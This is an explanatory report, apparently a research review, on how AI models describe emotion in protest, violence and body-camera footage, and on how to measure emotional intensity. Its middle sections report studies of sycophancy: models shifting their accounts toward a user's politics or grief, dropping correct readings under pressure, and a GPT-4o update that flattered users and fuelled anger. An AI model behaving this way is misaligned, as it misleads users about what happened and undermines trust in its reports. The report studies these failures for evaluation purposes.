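A low score shows that a model disagreed with the label, which may be wrong. Some of the clips in *MME-Emotion* come from IEMOCAP, a collection of scenes performed by actors. As Barrett and colleagues point out, scientists have no objective test for a particular emotion, so "accuracy" usually means agreement between people.

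GPT-4o's results in *MME-Emotion* suggest that a model can give a convincing explanation and still choose the wrong label. GPT-4o named the labelled emotion 27.8% of the time, but 79.8% of its reasoning steps were accepted by the judge, which was also GPT-4o. Using the same model as judge may have biased the scores in its favour, although five human experts gave scores very similar to the judge's on a sample of steps from various models.

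Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested free-form descriptions, which are closer to what a news assistant writes. They split each description into single claims and had an automated judge check whether the recording supported them. This is the percentage of claims that it did not support, for six of the 19 models:

| Model | Facial expression | Movement | Voice | Inferences about emotion |
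|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 12.1 | – | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 6.5 | 15.5 | 23.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 15.8 | 27.6 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 23.8 | 18.7 | – | 25.9 |
| AffectGPT | 37.7 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 27.3 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 40.7 | 77.9 | 40.0 | 33.4 |

The first three models described faces much more reliably than feelings, which supports describing only behaviour. But behaviour includes sound, and about a quarter of the claims Qwen3-Omni and Gemini made about voices had no support. "His voice breaks" may therefore be a riskier description than "he opens his mouth wide".

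AffectGPT and Emotion-LLaMA, two models built specifically for emotion, invented physical evidence more often than they drew unsupported conclusions. Asking a model to justify calling someone "terrified" is therefore a weak safeguard, because it may make up trembling hands. Zeng and colleagues also tried two existing methods for reducing invented details, which lowered false claims about sound but substantially increased false claims about expressions and actions.

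*EmotionHallucer* (2025) tested 38 models and found that they did better on questions about the psychology of emotion than on perceiving emotion in real material, so a lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be their main difficulty. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes.

### Race, gender and culture

People's errors about anger depend partly on whose face they see. *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception* (Summerell, Shuttleworth and colleagues, 2025) reports the crowd effect in two of three online experiments, which had 395 participants in total. Participants overestimated men's anger more than women's, by half a point on a 50-point scale in the first experiment. They also overestimated anger more in Black individuals than in White individuals. For crowds, they overestimated anger more when the faces were White, the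 opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A simple correction for racial bias could therefore reduce errors about one person but increase errors about a crowd of twelve.

The evidence on models is thinner. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs of people of five races in seven occupations and had each model describe every photograph 16 times. They compared the sentiment of the descriptions and the use of stereotyped words. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Midjourney showed the strongest biases, particularly in descriptions of Middle Eastern and Black people. But the photographs differed between groups, so some of the gap may reflect their content. The researchers also scored the wording of whole descriptions, which doesn't show whether a model misread anyone's feelings.

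Cultural differences could lead AI descriptions to understate emotion as well as exaggerate it. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that many facial expressions were subtler in Japan than in North America and Europe. A model that learned mainly from American faces might describe a grieving Japanese father as composed.

### What a violence score can hide

Researchers who study protests often want one number for how violent a picture looks. *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images* (Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo, 2017) introduced a much-used dataset of 40,764 pictures, built at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Only the 11,659 pictures that show protests have violence scores. The rest show similar scenes, such as stadium crowds, so that a model can learn to tell them from protests.

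The team made 58,295 random pairs of protest pictures and asked ten online workers to choose the more violent picture in each pair. They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every picture a strength so that:

chance of choosing A over B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, raters should choose A three times out of four.

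To check agreement, the researchers split the raters randomly into two groups and correlated their scores. Agreement was good for violence (0.72) but weaker for anger (0.57), fear (0.42) and sadness (0.36). Some of the difference may come from the method, because raters compared pairs of pictures for violence but rated emotions one picture at a time. If people can't agree whether protesters look sad, a model trained on their average scores has little to learn from. The researchers' model matched the average violence scores closely (0.90) but the sadness scores poorly (0.34).

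Matching the average is a problem if raters disagree for a reason. Suppose one picture shows police with raised batons and another shows a burning car. Five raters think batons are more violent, and the other five think fire is. The pictures get equal strengths, as they would if all ten raters had chosen at random and split evenly. If the researchers had recruited eight raters who think batons are more violent and two who think fire is, the police picture would get four times the strength of the car picture, even though neither picture had changed.

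Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, looked for a political pattern in the UCLA scores. She trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political pictures by 5,575 American adults to predict which groups would view a new picture more favourably, and applied it to 2,343 protest pictures from the UCLA dataset. The higher a picture's violence score, the more likely the classifier was to predict that Republicans would rate it more favourably than Democrats would (a correlation of 0.42).

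This doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats see different amounts of violence, since Won and colleagues didn't record their raters' politics and the reactions in Sirotkina's analysis are predictions. It also doesn't show that Republicans like violence, because pictures with police tend to have higher violence scores and Republicans may view the police more favourably. A direct test would be to ask people from both parties to compare the same pairs.

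A violence score also doesn't show who did what. The push might get the same score whether the officer pushes the woman or she pushes him. If the officer pushed her, a system that turned a high score into "a violent protest" would attribute his action to the marchers.

### Police body-camera footage

Until recently, AI tools for police body-camera footage, such as Draft One, worked only from the sound. In November 2026, Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested systems that also analyse the picture, using 27 British recordings that last 118 minutes in total. The best was their own combination of a model that describes video, another that transcribes speech, and GPT-5, which merges the two. These are the error rates, in per cent:

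| System | Unsupported events | Utterances with wrong or missing speaker | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 13.6 | 27.7 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2 | 30.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7 | 36.2 | 12.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5 | 47.6 | 13.7 |

An event is, for example, an arrest, the use of a Taser or an assault on an officer. An automated judge checked every reported event against the recording to decide whether the recording supported it. Duplicates and events with only partial or uncertain support counted as unsupported, so not all of the 13.6% were invented. On a sample of 100 events, the judge's decisions matched those of human annotators 96 times. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 events that the annotators had found unsupported, but with so few cases the true rate of that mistake could be as high as one in five. The 13.6% also does not include events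 that the system missed.

For the speaker figure, the system had to label the speaker of each line as an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The 27.7% includes lines the system missed altogether, so it assigned the wrong role to fewer than 27.7% of lines. However, the measure doesn't penalize confusing two people who have the same role. If a system attributed the man's shout of "She did nothing!" to the woman on the ground, its answer would count as correct because both are members of the public.

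The sample can't show how often these systems would fail in everyday police work. News outlets published 24 of the 27 recordings, so severe and notorious incidents are over-represented, and the models may have seen some of the recordings in training. Two other AI models proposed the list of events and annotators corrected it, but the annotators may have overlooked events that neither model proposed. Mustafa and Husain ran each system only once. Every system did worst at detecting events in the three recordings that consist mostly of shouting or crowd noise, the ones most like a protest.

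The test didn't measure emotion. The researchers removed labels such as "shouting" before comparing transcripts, so a system got no credit for noting how somebody spoke. But the errors the test did measure would distort an emotional description. If a system attributed "She did nothing!" to a police officer, readers would mistake a bystander's distress for a fellow officer's admission. If it reported that the woman had struck the officer first, they would think the screams were a reaction to her.

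A system can reliably attribute emotion to people in footage only if it knows who they are. When it doesn't, "someone shouts that she did nothing" is better than a confident guess. Mustafa and Husain recommend that no output enter a police record until a person has checked it against the footage, though they didn't measure how long that would take or how many errors reviewers would catch.

### What European law restricts

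The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as data from faces and, in some cases, voices. Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Organisations that use such a system must also tell the people exposed to it, except in some lawful police work. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so that date may have changed.

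A text description that keeps to behaviour probably falls outside these rules. The Act's preamble excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless a system uses them to infer emotion. A product designed to add "The man is furious" to "A man shouts, his voice breaking" would be making that kind of inference, and could well count as emotion recognition. It is less clear whether a general-purpose model that occasionally writes such a sentence would count, because the definition depends on the system's purpose. A system that works only from a transcript has a stronger case for exemption, since the Commission's 2025 guidance on the ban does not treat written text as biometric data.

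The same software could face different rules depending on whom it describes. A police force that used it to infer its own officers' moods from body-camera footage might break the workplace ban. If the force used it to infer protesters' moods from the same footage, the high-risk rules would more likely apply.

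## Whether the tone follows the footage or the user

Suppose both brothers upload the protest clip and ask an AI model what happens in it. The officer's brother adds that the press is hounding a good man, and the woman's brother adds that a thug attacked his sister. The model might then tell the officer's brother that the woman "falls after contact with a police officer" and tell the woman's brother that the officer "hurls" her to the ground. Since the footage is the same, that difference would come from what the brothers added.

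Sycophancy in tone occurs when a model's description of the same footage changes to match the user's stated view or feelings. The change has to be towards the user's view, because models often vary the wording of the same answer at random. It may show in a verb, a judgement, the emotion attributed to the crowd, or a detail left out.

Agreeing with a user is often right. If the woman's brother says the officer pushed her, and the officer did, the model should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A useful check with footage is whether the other brother would have received the same account.

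### Gentler wording or different facts

Some adjustments to the user are harmless. Suppose a woman asks about a video of a shooting in which her brother died. A model could tell her that it is sorry, that the video shows a man shooting her brother at close range, and that it can describe the wound if she wants. A news editor who asks about the same video might get a description of the wound straight away, without condolences. Both learn who did what and that it was serious. But if the brother cried out and the model tells his sister that he seems to have felt no pain, it has changed the content as well as the tone.

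One test is to imagine the two users swapping answers. If each would still believe the same things about what happened, who did it and how serious it was, the model has adapted only its manner to the user.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) draws a similar line, allowing a model to mirror the user's tone but requiring its reasoning, coverage and factual basis to stay neutral. That is too loose for descriptions of footage, because a word like "brutal" conveys both tone and judgement. A stricter rule would put no limit on how gently the model addresses the user, but would require it to describe the people in the video with the same verbs and gravity whatever the user's tone. Users who openly ask for more or less detail are a separate case, since they know what they have chosen.

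In practice, training a model to be gentle can also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations with AI models and rewrote the answers to be warmer while aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten answers, then tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. These were the average increases in the error rate after warmth training:

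| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness made the problem worse, so a bereaved user may be the most likely to be told a comforting falsehood. Anger made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring in the case of the two brothers. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability, so the training had not simply damaged them.

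The experiment doesn't show that every kind of gentleness has this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, along with empathy and informality, and a model that learns to validate people may well validate their mistakes too. Condolences followed by a plain account might do no harm. The experiment also used questions with definite answers and models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

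### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy has long been a suspected side effect of preference training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined data that Anthropic had collected by asking people which of two answers was more helpful. They described each pair by 23 features and used a statistical model to see which predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favored truthful answers. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a reward model trained on such choices may learn that "agreement is good", and a model trained to score well on it then agrees more often, even with false premises.

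Raters who disagree may push a model towards neutral wording, because a plain summary is everyone's second choice, but only if the reward model has no information about which side a rater is on. If the user's message reveals it, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to a description that condemns the officer for people who blame him, and to one that condemns the woman for people who blame her. Training would then produce a slanted description for each side instead of a neutral one for both.

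Raters can reward a slanted description in good faith. In a study by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, *'They Saw a Protest'* (2011), people watched a video of a demonstration. Half believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed they were outside a military recruitment office, protesting against the "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members. Viewers who were told the same cause but had opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did viewers with similar outlooks who were told different causes. A rater who prefers the description that matches their own impression may sincerely think it is the accurate one.

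Newer evidence suggests that human preferences are only part of the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of preference data and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made mistaken claims about morality or other people, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters are ordinary users who often vote on answers to their own questions. This may be why they rewarded agreement about who was in the wrong, which is also what the two brothers are asking about.

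Developers can also introduce the problem through the instructions they give to AI raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on instructions that emphasised each value or its opposite. On average, the versions trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, and the opposite versions did so in 36.9%. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. Still, a developer who wants compassionate descriptions of grief could easily write instructions that unintentionally reward inappropriate agreement.

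### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A model that fuels anger in conversation could plausibly do the same when an angry person asks it to describe a video.

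OpenAI initially believed that several changes, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that the model's memory of users sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It hasn't published an experiment that separates these causes, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

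Before OpenAI released the model, a few expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those results, and later called that the wrong decision.

Users may like sycophantic answers even when the answers harm them. Myra Cheng and her colleagues use the term social sycophancy for protecting a user's self-image on questions with no definite answer. Their paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which people used AI to think through personal conflicts. People who received sycophantic answers were less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were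 more willing to use it again.

The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person or their perspective. A comparable description of the protest clip, written for the officer's brother, would leave out the screams. He would be unlikely to give it a thumbs-down, because he wouldn't know they had been left out.

### When users contradict what a model sees

Models also give up correct readings of images and video when users contradict them. In *Flattery in Motion* (2025), Zhou, Hendy and colleagues tested nine versions of six video models with 367 videos and 6,367 multiple-choice questions. They measured misleading susceptibility as:

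correct answers that became wrong under pressure ÷ all answers that were correct at first

The nine models averaged 27.8%, with GPT-4o mini at 13.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 38.0% and LLaVA-OneVision at 52.1%. These rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose videos on which one of the nine, the smallest Qwen model, was easy to mislead.

Susceptibility varied with the type of question. It was 9.6% for questions about where something happened, 22.5% for questions about what would happen next, and also fairly high for questions about causes. A model may therefore keep its answer that the woman fell onto the road but change its answer about why the officer pushed her. When Zhou and colleagues told the same small Qwen model to verify its answer against the footage, its average susceptibility rose from 44.9% to 52.8%.

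Newer models have the same weakness with still images. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, used questions about clocks, medical slides, mathematical figures and pictures that invite stereotypes. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly, then had a user assert a wrong answer, either in the original question or after the model had replied. This is how often, in per cent, the models adopted the wrong answer:

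| Model | Wrong answer in the question | Wrong answer after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0 | 23.6 |

Users didn't have to be forceful. When the question contained the wrong answer, simply stating it worked 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for claiming authority and about 24% for expressing confidence. A question that assumes an attack, such as "What happens after he attacks her?", might therefore influence a description more than a long complaint about the police. But these tests involved clocks and medical slides rather than street protests, and none of them measured tone.

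### Does the user's politics change the description?

No published study seems to have tested whether models describe the same footage of protest or violence differently depending on the user's politics, and the closest evidence is about text.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 short accounts of news events, each with evidence for both the left and the right. In one, stricter air-quality rules brought more investment in renewable energy and higher costs for factories. They asked 13 models to comment on the events in up to 200 words, sometimes including the user's political type, opinion or both in the prompt. Three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and checked it for loaded framing and one-sided omissions.

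Details about the user shifted the commentary. The models that shifted most in response to a user's opinion were not necessarily those that shifted most in response to a political label, and giving both generally had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. A test using footage would need a similar design, which keeps the event fixed and changes only the user. But the researchers asked for opinions, which gives a model more freedom than a request to describe what happened, and the events concerned subjects such as energy and welfare, not injuries.

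A user's wording can change a model's answer even if the user never mentions their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in rival vocabularies, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for models with public weights and 4.2% for closed ones. Stating the user's ideology also moved the models' answers towards it. Asking about "the rioter" rather than "the protester" in the protest clip could have a similar effect, though describing a push is a different task from choosing a side on immigration.

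An assistant that remembers its users may adapt to their views even when the question gives no hint of them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question designed to invite agreement, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It rose for every model, by 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, so a large increase is not inevitable. The profiles were invented and came immediately before the question, so ordinary memory features may have less effect.

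OpenAI's test of political bias is the most relevant to angry users because it penalises amplifying the user's political language. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than earlier models, although a GPT-5 model did the grading.

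The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. All the answers counted include recipes and computer code, so the estimate is little guide to how ChatGPT responds when the woman's brother asks about the clip.

We can reasonably infer that descriptions of protest and violence sometimes lean towards the user's politics. The lean is probably greater when the footage is ambiguous, for example when a crowd could be either angry or afraid. The size of the effect is unknown, and results from opinions and multiple-choice questions are a poor basis for estimating it. A model given good footage and simply asked to describe it could do much better than these tests suggest.

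### Is neutral wording a way out?

There is some evidence that a neutral style helps accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three models to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. But the researchers counted wrong answers to factual questions, so they did not test whether a cold model describing footage would leave out details such as screams.

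A model that wrote "contact" for both brothers would not be sycophantic, because its description would not depend on the user, but the word would still suit the officer's brother better.

AI summaries of news can have this kind of uneven effect. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of American news articles from the AI tools in three web browsers. The tools toned down the anger in 56% of angry articles and added anger to only 2% of the others. They also made 41% of pro-Republican articles more neutral towards the party, but only 23% of anti-Republican ones. The researchers suspect that the articles expressed these views in different ways, so the gap may not come from a political preference in the models. Whatever the cause, the summaries toned down support for the party more often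 than criticism of it.

A drop in anger isn't always a fault, since some of the anger may have been the writer's own. Removing a columnist's indignation is very different from removing the anger of mourners at a funeral, but the study's overall anger score doesn't distinguish them.

A model can also play down an event to avoid offending someone other than the user. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes the 1989 photograph of a man blocking tanks in Beijing as "a military parade". The phrase is calm and neutral, and because the model hasn't refused to answer, the user has no sign that anything is missing.

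Flattening can also be sycophantic. A model that tells the dead man's sister he felt no pain has adjusted its account to suit her feelings, even if its language is restrained. A paired test, which gives a model the same footage with different user comments, could reveal this if the model mentioned the cry to the editor but not to the sister. The test would miss a model that writes "contact" for every user, so someone also has to compare the descriptions with the footage.

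## How to train and test for the right emotional intensity

Before testers can call a description too emotional or too flat, someone has to decide how emotional it should be. Developers could try to match the emotion that people in the footage show, the reactions of a varied panel of viewers, or the tone of an original report. Each target suits a different view of what AI descriptions are for.

### Choosing a target

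The right intensity for a description depends on what the developer wants it to match. In an invented example, testers rate the protest clip from 0, for no emotion, to 10, for the strongest they can imagine. They might give the bystanders' fear an 8. A panel that includes both brothers, a police trainer and some strangers might report feelings that average 6. A broadcaster's version, with a voice-over about officers restoring order, might get a 2. A description rated 6 would then be too weak to match the bystanders, right for the panel, and far too strong for the broadcaster.

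Matching depicted affect suits people who favour attribution. Testers rate each person in the footage separately, since the crowd's fear isn't evidence of how the officer felt. A description is right if it attributes to each person the emotion they showed, at the strength they showed it. This target's weakness is that some people show very little emotion. The man standing motionless in front of a collapsed house might get a 1, so a description could match him perfectly and still leave readers unaware that anything serious had happened.

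A panel's response to the footage would reflect how serious the event was. Using that response as the target fits the view that emotion is part of what happened, because it treats the footage's effect on viewers as something a description should convey. But, as with the violence scores for protest pictures, the result depends on who is on the panel, and an average can hide disagreement among viewers. Developers could report the spread of responses as well as the average, and could ask panelists how serious the event was instead of how angry it made them feel.

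A model that matches the tone of an original report adds no feeling or judgement of its own, which suits supporters of neutral description. But the result may be far from neutral, because a faithful summary of a furious column would be furious. This target also works only if somebody has already reported the event, and it preserves the report's faults. If the reporter wrote "contact with a police officer", a faithful summary will repeat the phrase.

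Descriptions of raw news footage should probably mention only the emotions people show, with the amount of detail depending on how serious a varied panel thought the event was. A model that summarises an article should match the article's tone but attribute its judgements to the article.

### A worked example

Suppose a panel rates four clips at 2, 4, 6 and 8 for intensity. Other people use the same scale to rate an AI model's summaries of the clips at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The errors are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which average zero. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the model exaggerates the two calmer clips and understates the two more intense ones.

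Fitting a straight line to the four points reveals the problem:

summary intensity = intercept + slope × panel intensity

The slope is how much the summaries' intensity rises when the panel's rating rises by one point. Here it is 0.5, because the panel's ratings span 6 points and the summaries' ratings span only 3. The intercept is the intensity the line predicts for a clip the panel rated 0, here 2.5. Perfect summaries would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. This model shifts the intensity of every clip halfway towards 5, which is in effect its default tone.

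Two other invented models show why developers need more than the slope:

| Model | Summary ratings | Average error | Average size of error | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Always low | 1, 3, 5, 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Erratic | 4, 2, 4, 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model that is always low preserves the differences between clips, so a general instruction to write a little more vividly might fix it. The same instruction would make the compressed model's summaries of calm clips even worse. The erratic model has a perfect line, so only the errors for individual clips reveal that it misses every clip by 2 points and makes the clip rated 4 sound calmer than the one rated 2.

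Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, use a single score that penalises all these faults, the concordance correlation coefficient:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of panel ratings + variance of summary ratings + squared difference between their averages)

Ordinary correlation gives the compressed model a perfect score of 1 because its points lie on a line. Its concordance is 0.80, compared with 0.91 for the model that is always low and 0.71 for the erratic one. Concordance is useful for ranking models, but a developer also needs the slope, the intercept and the individual errors to find out what is wrong.

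Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, provide real figures for a similar calculation. They wrote five posts about the same change of job, ranging from flat to ecstatic, and had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass each one along a chain of 100 retellings. An AI judge rated the posts' intensity on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Post | Before | After 100 retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
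| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

A line fitted to these averages has a slope of about 0.46, so the retellings removed slightly more than half of the differences. News summaries rarely go through 100 retellings, but much of the loss came in the first ten. Oddly, the high-intensity post ended up calmer than the low-intensity one. With only one post at each level, this may also be due to the wording of that post.

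#### When the slope is misleading

A slope below 1 can have causes other than the model. If the panel is small, some of the variation in its ratings is chance, which even perfect summaries can't reproduce. When chance accounts for a fifth of the variation, perfect summaries will have a slope of about 0.8. Even the best text may also be less moving than video. Developers should therefore have skilled people describe the same clips and compare the model's slope with theirs.

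Summaries could have a slope of 1 and still convey the wrong emotion. One that turned the crowd's fear into equally strong excitement, for example, would have no error in intensity. Testers therefore need to rate each emotion separately, including emotions that should be absent.

A second experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara shows that the kind of emotion in a text can change when a model retells it. They wrote versions of the job post that each expressed one emotion. After 100 retellings, the judge still recognised anger in 94% of the angry posts but disgust in only 4% of the disgusted ones, most of which had come to sound hopeful. Anxiety remained in 96% of the anxious posts until the researchers asked the model to share the text with a human reader. The figure then fell to 27%, and more than half of the anxious posts became hopeful. Testers should therefore score the final text that users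 read, since a model may brighten its tone in the last step.

### What each measure misses

Word lists such as VADER and LIWC are consistent and need little computing power, but they only count vocabulary, so they can miss emotion conveyed by the events described. A description of a school after a shooting might read, "The other parents have left with their children. One couple is still waiting." Most readers would find this devastating, although it names no emotion.

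*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) contains emotional stories written to avoid emotional keywords. They have fewer words from the NRC emotion word list than the neutral stories written to match them. Scores from VADER, a sentiment analysis tool, differed between the two sets, but in the wrong direction for six of the eight emotions.

Sentiment and emotion classifiers use context, so they do somewhat better. The classifier tested in *AIPsy-Affect* detected that the stories were emotional, but it identified the right emotion only 5.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for texts that contained the usual keywords. Many classifiers also give only a label, so a summary half as strong as its source can receive the same "negative" label.

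Developers can write more test sentences like the one about the waiting couple. The software behind *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a set of test sentences about emotion, rejects any sentence containing one of 71 words and phrases. The list includes "terrified" and "sorrow", but also "screams" and "cries". This would be a bad rule for AI descriptions, because a description of the protest clip has to mention the screams.

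A word list also can't show whether a description is right. In *CANVAS*, Nagarajan (2026) used word lists to check 150 AI descriptions of artworks for mentions of mood, colour and other features, and points out that a mention may be wrong. For instance, the word "soft" counted as a mention of texture but often described the light.

Automatic tools may also be less sensitive to some people's emotions, as *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports. If a tool underrates the emotion in a grieving father's statement but not in an AI summary of it, a faithful summary will appear to exaggerate his grief, and the developer may tone it down.

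#### Distances between emotions

Another approach scores a text and its source for several emotions and measures how far apart the scores are. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common choice, compares each emotion's share of the total and is zero when the shares are identical. It would be zero for a source with 6 points of fear and 2 of anger and a summary with 3 of fear and 1 of anger, although the summary is half as intense. It also ignores how similar emotions are, so it penalizes mistaking fear for anxiety as much as mistaking it for joy.

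In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026) removed the emotion from transcripts of YouTube monologues, had five models put it back, and asked people which emotion they perceived. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.72 on a standard measure. They also used two graded measures, which give smaller penalties for confusing similar emotions, and on the more forgiving one the models scored between 0.93 and 0.96. It makes sense to treat some mistakes as minor, but the more forgiving measure is little help in choosing between models because their scores are so close.

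They also found that models' scores for recognising emotion were a rather poor guide to how well the models conveyed it in writing. Five models are too few to be conclusive, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model which correctly identifies fear in a clip will also convey it well.

None of these measures checks whether a description is right about who felt what, and when. *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* (2026) describes a test in which a model extracts each speaker's sequence of emotions from a summary, and researchers compare it with the real sequence. For the protest clip, a similar test would catch a summary that put the screams before the push.

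#### AI judges and human panels

An AI judge can correctly interpret the sentence about the waiting couple and can rate thousands of summaries cheaply. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of images correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. But a judge that halved every difference between items could still get a correlation of 1. Fabozzi and colleagues used concordance, which penalizes that error, to test ratings of short conversational phrases. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for valence but only 0.54 for arousal, so an ordinary model may be a poor judge of intensity in particular. Training on human ratings raised one Mistral model's arousal score from 0.49 to 0.74.

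Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are accurate, because two models can share the same mistakes. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and treats it as a sign that GPT-4o is objective. Both models may, for example, rely too much on vocabulary. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), models tended to agree best with people about emotions that have obvious keywords, such as gratitude and love.

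Only human panels can show how a description affects readers, but they are slow and expensive, and their members disagree. In Jafari and colleagues' experiment, agreement about the emotion in the rewritten texts was between 0.38 and 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers often deal with disagreement by discarding the difficult cases. *EmoVid* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a human-labelled film or cartoon clip only if at least two of three people gave it the same label. A protest dataset built that way would lose many of the clips that divide viewers, which are the ones a news assistant most needs to handle well.

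A sensible compromise is to have a panel rate a few hundred clips and descriptions, then have an AI judge rate the same sample. Developers should use the judge for the rest only if it ranks the sample in the same order as the panel and its scores rise as steeply as the panel's from mild to intense items. They should repeat the comparison whenever they change the judge.

### Preserving the moral force of a news article

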